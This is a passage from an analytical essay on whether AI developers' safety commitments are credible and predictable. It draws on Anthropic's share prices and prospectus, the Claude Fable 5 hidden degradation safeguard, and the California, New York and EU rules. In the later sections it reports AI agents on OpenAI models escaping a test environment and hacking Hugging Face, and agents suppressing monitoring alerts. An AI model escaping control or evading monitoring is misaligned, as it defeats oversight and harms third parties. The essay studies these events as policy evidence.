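| 19 November | $97.17 | – | First day of trading; offer price $83 |
| 20 November | about $89 | −8.5% | Technology sell-off; end of price support |
| 23 November | about $88 | −1.4% | Rally in other AI shares |
| 24 November | about $82 | −6.6% | Sell-off in AI shares |
| 25 November | $82.79 | +1.1% | – |
| 27 November | $91.88 | +11.0% | Rebound in AI shares |
| 30 November | $106.45 | +15.9% | Amodei's essay; entry into MSCI indexes |
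| 2 December | $111.78 | +5.0% over two days | – |
| 3 December | $121.04 | +8.3% | Entry into the Nasdaq 100 announced after the close |

The five changes before 30 November have a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points. With so few observations and no adjustment for the market, a rise in the share price would have had to be about 22% to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The price had risen 11% on the previous trading day, when Amodei published no essay.

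### What else could have moved the price

The news was probably out before trading began, since finanzen.at listed the Financial Times' *Anthropic delays next model launch to improve safety* (2026) at 15:09, which is 9:09 in New York if the Austrian site uses Vienna time. The 5.3% rise at the opening is therefore a better measure of the first reaction than the full day's 15.9%. Investors can absorb news of a six-week delay within minutes, so the further 10% rise between the opening and the close probably had other causes.

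One likely cause is index buying. MSCI, whose indexes many funds track, was adding Anthropic at that day's close, and those funds have to buy new members whatever they think of the company's safety policy. *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) cites an estimate that index-tracking funds could buy up to 30% of the offered shares by year-end. Investors had known the MSCI date for at least six days and could have bought earlier, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from index buying.

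The essay also contained news unrelated to the delay. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own and that Claude was speeding up the work. Mynavi News (2026) connects this passage to falls in the share prices of Salesforce, Adobe and Workday, which sell business software. If the passage lowered their share prices, it could also have raised Anthropic's. Amodei's proposed law might also have raised Anthropic's share price. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, argues that a newly rich company can afford evaluators and waiting periods much more easily than a small rival.

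There were also rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat common encryption and that its November revenue had beaten expectations. The company had not confirmed the encryption rumour, and some experts doubted it.

Even in a calm market, researchers would struggle to detect the cost of a six-week delay with an event study. If the delay pushed all of Anthropic's future profits back by six weeks and investors discounted those profits at 10% a year, the company's value would fall by about 1.2%, or roughly $14 billion. A 1.2% fall is less than a sixth of the share's typical daily movement in its first days of trading. If the share stayed that volatile, researchers would need more than 300 similar announcements to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The cost could be larger if customers left for a rival and didn't come back.

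Anthropic's shares were down 2.6% in premarket trading in New York on 1 December, according to *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026). They then rose to $121.04 by the close on 3 December. Overnight they fell to about $117, after a report that OpenAI's revenue was well below target (*Anthropic Aktie* (2026)). A longer event window would be harder to interpret because the shares were due to join the Russell 1000 index on 11 December and the Nasdaq 100 ten days later, and existing holders could sell up to 303 million more shares between those dates (finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?* (2026)).

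The rise makes it unlikely that investors saw the announcement as a disaster. It doesn't show that they approved of the delay, since other good news could have hidden a small loss. Even a 5% gain caused entirely by the announcement wouldn't show that they trusted Anthropic's rules, because they might have inferred that its next model was unusually powerful.

AI shares had instead fallen sharply on Wall Street after Amodei's first essay in September called for slower progress across the industry and Altman and Musk agreed, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. Perhaps investors mind a slowdown of the whole industry more than a short delay at one company. But the essay also warned of the damage AI agents could soon do, and that warning alone could have lowered share prices.

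A share price is also a poor measure of predictability, because it reflects how much investors think a company is worth, and that can rise while they become less sure what the company will do. The spread of analysts' forecasts would be a better measure. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* (2026) lists four price targets from before the essay, ranging from $135 to $300. If later targets were closer together, that would be some evidence of steadier expectations about the company, though not specifically about its releases.

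### What investors already knew

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before selling them shares. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus that it had delayed pre-training of a new frontier base model to better protect its weights from theft. Tech Trenches quotes the length of the delay as "more than a month". This is almost certainly the delay that Amodei announced on 30 November.

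Anyone who studied the filing knew about the delay before buying a share. On 30 November they learned the new starting date, that Anthropic might extend the delay, and that it also wanted time to work on alignment. They also learned about the staff transfers and the 14-day wait. An event study of the delay should start on 26 October, when the shares were not yet trading.

Prediction markets offer a rough substitute for that period. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reports that, judging by these markets, Anthropic's value fell about 4% on its third-quarter revenue figure, which became known around the time of the filing. He attributes the fall to disappointing growth. Because the delay became public at nearly the same time, the fall, like the later rise, is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

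In the filing, Anthropic describes delay mainly as a business risk, warning that pauses in training could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. In an earlier draft, which Reuters saw in September, it had explained that new models drive customers' use of its services and therefore its revenue. It had also called safety work "resource-intensive" with uncertain returns, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, but did not say how much it spent.

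Anthropic also told investors that if it did not slow down enough, its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place, which could lead to accidents, government intervention and damage to its business (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes a passage saying that Anthropic might discover some abilities only after release and then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". A customer could read this as a warning that a model already on sale may change or be withdrawn.

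Public shareholders have little say over whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that a single share held by the company's founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. The board can amend the Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the Trust, so public shareholders could not force Anthropic to keep or drop a rule.

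### A public promise and a risk factor

Anthropic has described its willingness to delay in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promises the public certain conduct, and in the "risk factors" section of its prospectus, which warns investors about what could reduce the value of their shares.

When Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards, in May 2025, TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* described conditional release policies as voluntary and open to change at any time. Breaking Anthropic's policy carried no outside penalty except possible damage to the company's reputation. Investors, by contrast, can sue under the US Securities Act of 1933 over a materially false or misleading statement in a prospectus.

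Companies also have an incentive to sound careful when they make public promises, but when they write risk factors they are safest listing everything that might go wrong. Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing. Jay Ritter, who studies stock offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common in such filings (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

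A warning that pauses "could" delay revenue is of little use to a forecaster because it would be hard to prove wrong. A statement that Anthropic has already delayed a training run is more useful, since the company could be sued if it were false. Even Tech Trenches, which suspects Anthropic of turning its fears into marketing, accepts for this reason that the company did delay something, but adds that the dates come only from Anthropic.

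Securities law also required Anthropic to disclose changes as they happened. The company reported in amendments to its prospectus that it was close to its threshold for accelerated AI research, and then that it had met it. Most published frameworks do not guarantee that investors will be told when a company reaches a threshold.

But a risk factor doesn't commit the company to doing anything about the risk. Although the prospectus gave outsiders better information about the condition, an investor who learned that Anthropic had met the threshold still had to check the policy to see what followed. The policy did not necessarily require a delay.

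thezvi's reading of the filing shows how hard it was to predict the response. He concluded that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety, and that apart from accepting embedded evaluators, it would slow down only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later the company announced the 14-day wait, which it was trying alone. The wait is short, so thezvi was right about the scale of what Anthropic would do by itself. A forecaster who took his summary literally would still have missed it.

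### Do shareholders make pauses harder?

One argument is that investors can learn from a pause because it costs money, just as compliance reveals more about a developer when complying is hard. The opposing argument is that public shareholders make pauses less likely because they dislike late products and missed revenue targets.

If the 16% rise was a response to the delay, it would weaken the first argument. A company whose shares gain $190 billion when it announces a pause has not shown that it will make a sacrifice, because an opportunist would announce the same pause. The delay is much evidence of Anthropic's commitment only if the company lost something that the share price did not reflect, such as part of its lead over rivals.

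Anthropic had probably made a larger sacrifice before it went public. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. The hold lasted about four months, while the training delay lasted at least six weeks. The hold is better evidence that Anthropic will accept a loss, but outsiders had to wait until October for Amodei's account of what the company had lost.

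itbb, in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, made the case against public ownership in June. A listed company has to answer for its results every quarter, so a delayed model can become a missed forecast, and activist shareholders can force votes. Anthropic has also signed contracts for enormous amounts of computing power. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal figure of around $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of it impossible to cancel. At that rate, six weeks of computing costs roughly $5–7 billion. The chips can do other work during a training delay, so the loss would be much smaller than that, but a long pause across the company would be expensive.

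The voting structure weakens this argument, because dissatisfied shareholders can sell their shares but cannot replace the founders. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this status could lead some investors to value the shares less. If it did, buyers would already have allowed for some delays.

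Anthropic removed its promise to pause in February 2026, when it was still private and had just raised $30 billion. That timing also counts against blaming public shareholders for everything, since competition and private investors were evidently enough to prompt the change. Going public may add to this pressure, because a lower share price makes it more expensive to pay staff in shares and to raise money, even if nobody can outvote the founders.

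The delay announced on 30 November can't settle the matter, because Anthropic decided on it before the listing. January will be a better test, because Anthropic will be deciding whether to extend the delay as a listed company, and investors will have had time to form an expectation about the date. But if training starts on time, outsiders will not know whether Anthropic was satisfied with its safeguards or gave in to pressure.

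itbb offers an explanation for which kinds of caution investors reward. In early 2026 Anthropic publicly refused to let the US military use Claude without restrictions. It lost a $200 million contract, but its valuation still rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in late May. Meanwhile SaferAI had lowered its grade for Anthropic's risk management from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later, without any visible effect on the price. itbb concludes that investors reward safety decisions they can see and ignore those hidden in training.

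The explanation is plausible, but the evidence has the same weakness as the events of 30 November. Anthropic's revenue grew from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second, which could explain the higher valuation even if investors were not rewarding the company for its principles. The grades may have had no effect because investors disagreed with them, or because investors did not expect weak risk management to cost the company money.

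### What users were told about Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first generally available model in its most capable class. According to the model's system card, requests caught by the biology and cybersecurity filters would go to an older, weaker model, and users would see a notice each time. This would have been familiar to readers of Anthropic's 2025 policy, which mentions switching users to a weaker model as an interim safeguard.

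The card also described a safeguard, "not visible to the user", that would make Fable 5 give worse answers to anyone it classified as using it to develop a rival's frontier system. itbb reports that researchers found the passage within hours, and Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the safeguard "secret sabotage". About a day later, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible but kept the restriction. A hidden limit is harder for customers to plan around than one they know about, and it makes them doubt answers that may be good.

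On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from using Fable or Mythos. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it suspended both models for everyone. According to itbb, the department acted because Amazon's chief executive had taken a report of a jailbreak to the White House. Amazon was one of at least six companies that contacted senior officials within a day. The White House called the flaw "very serious" but did not publish its evidence. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed the public account, thought the model had worked as intended.

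A customer could not have predicted the suspension of Fable 5 from Anthropic's published commitments, because it came after release and followed an official's decision, not a condition in the policy. A hospital or software firm might have learned from the policy which requests Fable 5 would refuse, but not that the whole model could be suspended three days after launch. By 9 November, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2, customers could buy models in this line again.

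The suspension makes trust in Anthropic's promises harder to measure. A company that lost access in June might have become more cautious about building on Claude, which would look like lower trust in Anthropic even though Anthropic had not broken a commitment.

### What followed GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI surprised its customers in a different way in September, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Customers kept the model they already had, and OpenAI later released GPT-6.2.

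OpenAI's revenue gives some indication of how customers responded to its products that autumn. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Anthropic Aktie*, annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, barely higher than two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's fourth-quarter target.

The Journal attributed the shortfall to a lukewarm reception for GPT-6.2, the model OpenAI did release. Anthropic had also released a strong competitor, Claude Opus 5.5, in late September. Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned might have brought in new customers, but revenue might also have been just as flat, or lower if the model had misled customers about its work.

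Total revenue also doesn't show the customer responses that would matter most here. One firm might have postponed a product it had planned around the October launch, while another might have trusted OpenAI more after the cancellation and signed a longer contract. To tell these responses apart, researchers would need contract records or interviews with customers who knew about the planned launch.

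### Trust and forecasts

In November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Nolan reports that the protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement. These people cared enough to sign a statement or join a protest, so we can't infer from their views how much the average customer or investor trusts the company.

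A representative survey would be better if its questions were about a particular promise. "Do you trust AI companies?" mixes opinions about privacy, jobs and the companies' leaders with beliefs about release decisions. It would be more useful to ask for the probability that a named developer will withhold a model by a given date if the required safeguards are not ready. Researchers could then compare the answers with what happened.

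itbb describes a forecasting market, opened when Anthropic's policy was new, on whether the company would ever pause. The probability of a pause fell from roughly a third to about 2% by June 2026, dropping further at each revision of the policy. On its face, this is the most direct evidence that people noticed the rewritten rules and lowered their expectations.

The market price is still difficult to interpret, because the probability of a pause depends on both the chance that Anthropic reaches a situation requiring one and the chance that it then complies. Traders who put these chances at 20% and 10% would arrive at 2%, as would traders who were certain that Anthropic would comply but saw only a 2% chance that it would ever have to. If the market had a closing date, its price would also tend to fall simply because less time remained.

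A few months later, Anthropic delayed pre-training. If that counts as a pause, a forecast of 2% has a Brier score of 0.96, worse than the 0.44 for the original forecast of a third, so the revisions would have misled traders. If it doesn't count, the 2% forecast still looks very accurate. Forecasters could avoid this ambiguity by stating in advance how long training must stop, at which stage, and whether a postponed start qualifies.

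### A study that could isolate the effect

None of these prices, filings or forecasts isolates the effect of a conditional commitment. The rise in Anthropic's shares coincided with too much other news to attribute it to a commitment, and the prediction market combined the probability of reaching a threshold with the probability of keeping a promise. A randomised forecasting study could separate these two probabilities.

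Researchers could recruit professional forecasters, business customers and investors before a developer tests its next model. Everyone would receive the same facts about the developer and its earlier models. A randomly chosen half would also read the exact rule that applies at a threshold, while the others would read a statement of about the same length on the developer's general aims. Participants would then estimate the chance that the model will reach the threshold. They would also estimate the chance of a general release by a fixed date if it does and if it does not.

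If the rule makes conduct easier to predict, people who have read it should give more similar estimates for a model past the threshold than people who have not. Researchers could repeat the questions after the developer announces its test results and score the answers once the date has passed. To detect a difference of five percentage points in the average estimate, they would need about 390 people in each group, assuming individual estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points. Recruiting them would be fairly easy, but it would take years for enough models to reach a threshold.

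The experiment would measure the effect of reading a rule. The rule might also influence people who have never read it, for example by pushing the developer to prepare its safeguards earlier. To capture that, researchers could track forecasts for several developers and compare developers that change a rule with those that don't. This would work best if developers announced amendments in advance, on dates unconnected with a launch. Otherwise, as with several of Anthropic's revisions, the comparison would tend to confuse the effect of the new rule with that of the new model.

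## What regulators rely on: laws, duties to publish and enforcement

Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and has been able to fine them for breaking it. Each developer sets the thresholds and most of the safeguards itself, and the conditions in its framework are legally binding until it changes the text.

### How a promise becomes a duty

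Two definitions in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) determine what a developer must publish. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish a framework. The others must publish basic information about each new model and must not mislead people about catastrophic risks.

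SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The developer decides which capability thresholds indicate that a model could pose such a risk. It must describe those thresholds and how it will apply safeguards, but the law does not specify how strict either must be.

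OpenAI has promised not to deploy a model that reaches its High threshold until the risks are sufficiently minimized. Before 2026, an outsider who spotted a breach of that promise could do little except criticize the company. Now California's attorney general, and no one else, can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Large developers must comply with the whole framework, including any clauses on pausing training or restricting internal use, where outsiders are least likely to notice a breach.

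Two reporting duties give the state some help in monitoring developers. With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that lawmakers removed the internal-use assessments from an earlier public disclosure requirement. State officials may therefore learn to predict a developer's conduct before its customers and investors can.

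Regulators can also learn about violations from employees. Some staff would know whether their company had paused a training run as its framework required, which few outsiders could tell. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who tell the attorney general about a violation they have reasonable cause to believe happened. Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous way to report internally.

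A large developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption covers only statements, so a developer that sincerely misread its own framework could still face a penalty for not following it.

### Thirty days to explain a change

Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define the term.

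The developer has 30 days to publish a change to its framework but can apply the change immediately. On a literal reading, it could loosen a condition, release a model under the looser version and publish the new text afterwards. This would carry some legal risk, because the developer would have to explain on the day of release how it had followed its framework. The 30 days can cover a whole release process, as OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model. SB 53 also would not prevent a company from announcing a looser rule and releasing a model a week later, much as Anthropic did with its security standard in May 2025.

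The required justification is still useful because it gives outsiders a dated reason to compare with what the company does next. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so it should still exist if a dispute arises later.

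### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's law. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*, both laws require large developers to publish frameworks that explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the state adopted California's $500 million revenue test before the act's effective date. The state also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

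The first version of New York's bill was also stricter about timing. It required a company to adopt a safety plan before releasing a model and to give the plan to the authorities. Developers must still publish their plans, but no longer before a release, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*. Customers may therefore get a model before they can read the plan.

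New York goes further than California in two respects. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White) reports that developers must disclose safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules. The office could eventually define vague terms without waiting for the legislature. Until it does, forecasters also have to predict its decisions.

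The EU's AI Act has required frontier developers to adopt a safety policy of this kind since August 2025, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models*. The details are in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. Signatories define their own risk tiers and commit to continuing with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They send the full framework, and each update, to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office therefore learns of a change sooner than a Californian reader would, but the public may see only a summary.

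| Rules | Who sets the threshold | Who may amend it | Notice of changes or plans | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's voluntary policy, 2026 | Developer | Developer's board | Publication by the day a change takes effect | No public body |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | Developer | New text and reasons within 30 days | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developer | Developer | Plan need not be public before a release | Attorney general and a new state office; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
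| EU AI Act, for signatories of the Code | Developer | Developer | Full text to the AI Office within five business days | European Commission; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all four cases the developer sets the threshold and can change it. The laws mainly affect what happens if a developer leaves its published commitment unchanged but doesn't follow it.

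### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over the duty to comply began within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as High in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had broken its own framework and therefore the law. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before deployment.

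OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It reads its framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combines High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in OpenAI's tests, and the company's internal experts agreed. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intention in the safety report published with the model. It also acknowledged having no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

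Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the framework before the release even if it was unclear. It also pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nolan reported no official outcome when she returned to the dispute in July. The allegation remains unproven and OpenAI denies it. Neither the law's penalty nor its ban on misleading statements has been publicly tested in this case.

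The Midas Project has the better argument on predictability, whoever is right about the law. A clarification published with the model comes too late to help anyone forecast the release. A reader who thought a High rating was enough to require the safeguards would have made the wrong forecast, and on OpenAI's account the company would not have broken any rule. Forecasting is even harder because OpenAI's defence depends on a property that the company says it can't measure definitively.

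The dispute could also discourage caution. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached High and was applying the label because it could not rule this out. If a precautionary label creates legal duties, a developer has a reason to wait for proof before applying it. OpenAI has not clearly responded this way, since it later gave GPT-6 Astra an even higher rating.

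### Inquiries and lawsuits after the July attack

In July, hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Several safety experts told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity, at which the framework required the company to halt development. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought a plain reading of the framework supported this, but accepted that the wording left room for dispute, because it was unclear whether the flaws the agents had exploited were severe enough to meet the threshold.

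This, too, was an allegation, and OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about it. When her article came out, SB 53 had required large developers to follow their frameworks for almost seven months. The article called the framework a voluntary commitment, not a legal requirement, which is right only about the choice of thresholds.

SB 53 has a separate duty to report critical safety incidents, but *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) explains that this duty did not cover the attack. Three of the four kinds of incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer to defeat its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but excludes tests designed to bring out that behaviour. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said passing such a narrow version was a mistake.

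California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, nonetheless opened an investigation into the attack and demanded information about other cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). His office was also monitoring how far the AI industry complied with state law. Such a subpoena compels a company to provide information but is not a finding that it has broken any rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

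Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair and fraudulent business practices. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was testing its models under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies. He also alleges that it missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

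OpenAI said the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. It pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the attack. No court has yet decided whether the account in Bonta's complaint is correct.

The same month, Public Citizen and three other groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order rather than SB 53's penalties, which only the attorney general can pursue. If courts accept such claims from private groups, developers will have to consider many more potential plaintiffs than SB 53 provides for.

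### Whether a penalty makes developers keep their word

A legal penalty should raise a developer's credibility if it makes breaking a rule more expensive than waiting. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is too small to do this by itself. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, so the company takes in $1 million every ten or eleven minutes.

If a developer would gain $100 million by releasing a model before its safeguards are ready, and the attorney general has an even chance of proving a breach, the expected penalty would match the gain only if the case covered 200 separate violations and each drew the $1 million maximum. SB 53 does not explain how to count violations, so an unsafe release might count as one violation or as one for every safeguard the developer left out.

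Lawmakers had considered tougher terms. According to the legislative analysis, the maximum penalty was once $10 million. The California Assembly described an earlier draft that would have required annual outside audits from 2030 to check whether developers followed their safety protocols. The enacted law only requires developers to describe their approach to using third parties, so the state depends on what developers submit, what their employees report and what outsiders discover.

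Other laws may deter developers more. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Either remedy could cost far more than a few million dollars. In the EU, the Commission could fine a company with a turnover of $50 billion up to $1.5 billion, but it would have to show a breach of the AI Act, and departing from a framework might not count as one.

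A court case can also reveal facts that a company would rather keep private. Bonta writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, its own blog posts and redacted messages. If he is right, legal powers have so far given outsiders an alarming figure but little that would help them predict the next release.

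Legal force has probably made these commitments somewhat more credible, mainly through the prospect of lawsuits, witnesses and bad publicity. The evidence is thin, since no developer is publicly known to have waited at a threshold because of SB 53. A developer could have done so without the public knowing, because avoided lawsuits are rarely reported.

### Whether liability makes the promises vaguer

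Developers can also protect themselves by promising less. SB 53 makes it riskier for a company to write "we will halt" but not "we may consider halting", because the second commitment is almost impossible to break.

Even a small change in drafting could cancel the benefit of enforcement. In the earlier example, the developer had a 30% chance of removing its rule and a 90% chance of following it if the rule stayed in place, so it would wait with a probability of 63%. Suppose the law raises the 90% to 98% but also makes removal more likely. If the chance of removal rises above about 36%, the developer is less likely to wait than it would be without the law (0.98 × 0.64 ≈ 0.63), and outsiders are worse off.

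Texts from before and after January 2026 give only weak support to this worry. Vague language was already common in the frameworks that SaferAI and METR surveyed in 2025. Some companies may have been anticipating SB 53 by then, but much of the wording is older than the law.

In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The timing fits the worry, but the company gave other reasons, and it had been loosening parts of its policy since 2024. It had also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California in December 2025, so the Responsible Scaling Policy may not have been the document that most exposed it to penalties.

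A developer can limit its liability by keeping the two documents separate, with what it is sure of achieving in the legal framework and its more ambitious promises in a voluntary one. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk wherever they appear, including in the voluntary document. But breaking a voluntary promise is harder to punish than failing to follow the legal framework, so a forecaster has to find out which document a promise is in before deciding how much the law supports it.

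OpenAI's conduct is some evidence against the worry. Its framework's instruction to halt development at the Critical threshold stayed in place for more than seven months after SB 53 took effect, even though the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute showed how a watchdog could use the framework against the company. OpenAI announced a rewrite only in August, when its models were close to that threshold. If the new text weakens the instruction, possible reasons will include liability and the expense of halting.

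In the Codex dispute, OpenAI narrowed a rule by interpreting it, without changing the framework. It explained in another document that a safeguard applied in fewer cases than some readers had thought. Researchers who compare only successive versions of frameworks would miss this.

Bonta's complaint may also discourage openness, because it uses OpenAI's own disclosures against the company. According to the Associated Press, he cites OpenAI's report that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and a research report in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise. But he also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, so saying nothing is risky too.

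A fairer test would compare how often frameworks use "will" and "may" for the same steps before and after January 2026. Developers with revenue just below $500 million could be the comparison group, because SB 53 does not require frameworks from them. Both groups have so few developers that the answer would remain uncertain for some time.

### Thresholds set by public bodies

If a public body set the threshold and tested the models, a developer could no longer rewrite its own condition as a model approached the threshold, or decide for itself that the model had not reached it. Frontier developers would then be more like the central banks, which tied their guidance to unemployment figures that somebody else produced.

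Amodei's legislative proposals go furthest in this direction, since they would let public bodies block training that posed an unacceptable risk and lengthen the wait before a new model helps to build its successor. OpenAI's proposal to make safety cases mandatory leaves more to the developer, which would still choose the safety argument. Outsiders would know that the developer had to write a safety case before continuing training, but not whether training would continue.

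A public authority's decisions are predictable only if it also publishes its conditions and follows them. Customers had no published threshold to consult when the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June. An authority with broad powers and a vague standard such as "unacceptable risk" could surprise users more often than a developer would.

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed an accord with President Trump on what he calls super intelligence. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles that voluntarily holds the companies to "robust internal controls". The CBS article mentions no capability threshold or required response, so the accord is much less useful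 to a forecaster than any of the companies' better frameworks.

Critics, including on the blog Tech Trenches, worry that mandatory rules would protect the leading companies. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring only developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a framework. But a well-funded start-up could train a frontier model before reaching that threshold, and it would not have to state any release conditions. Larger rivals might then cite that model when invoking their own competitor clauses.

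State law may not last in its present form either. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and in 2025 Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety. Bonta has opposed several federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI, but he also joined other attorneys general in asking Congress to regulate the largest developers. A single federal law could be easier to follow than separate state rules, and it could bind developers wherever they operate. If Congress replaced the state laws with something weaker, developers' frameworks could become voluntary again. Anyone forecasting how a developer will behave at a threshold in 2028 therefore has to estimate whether the law will still require it to follow its framework.
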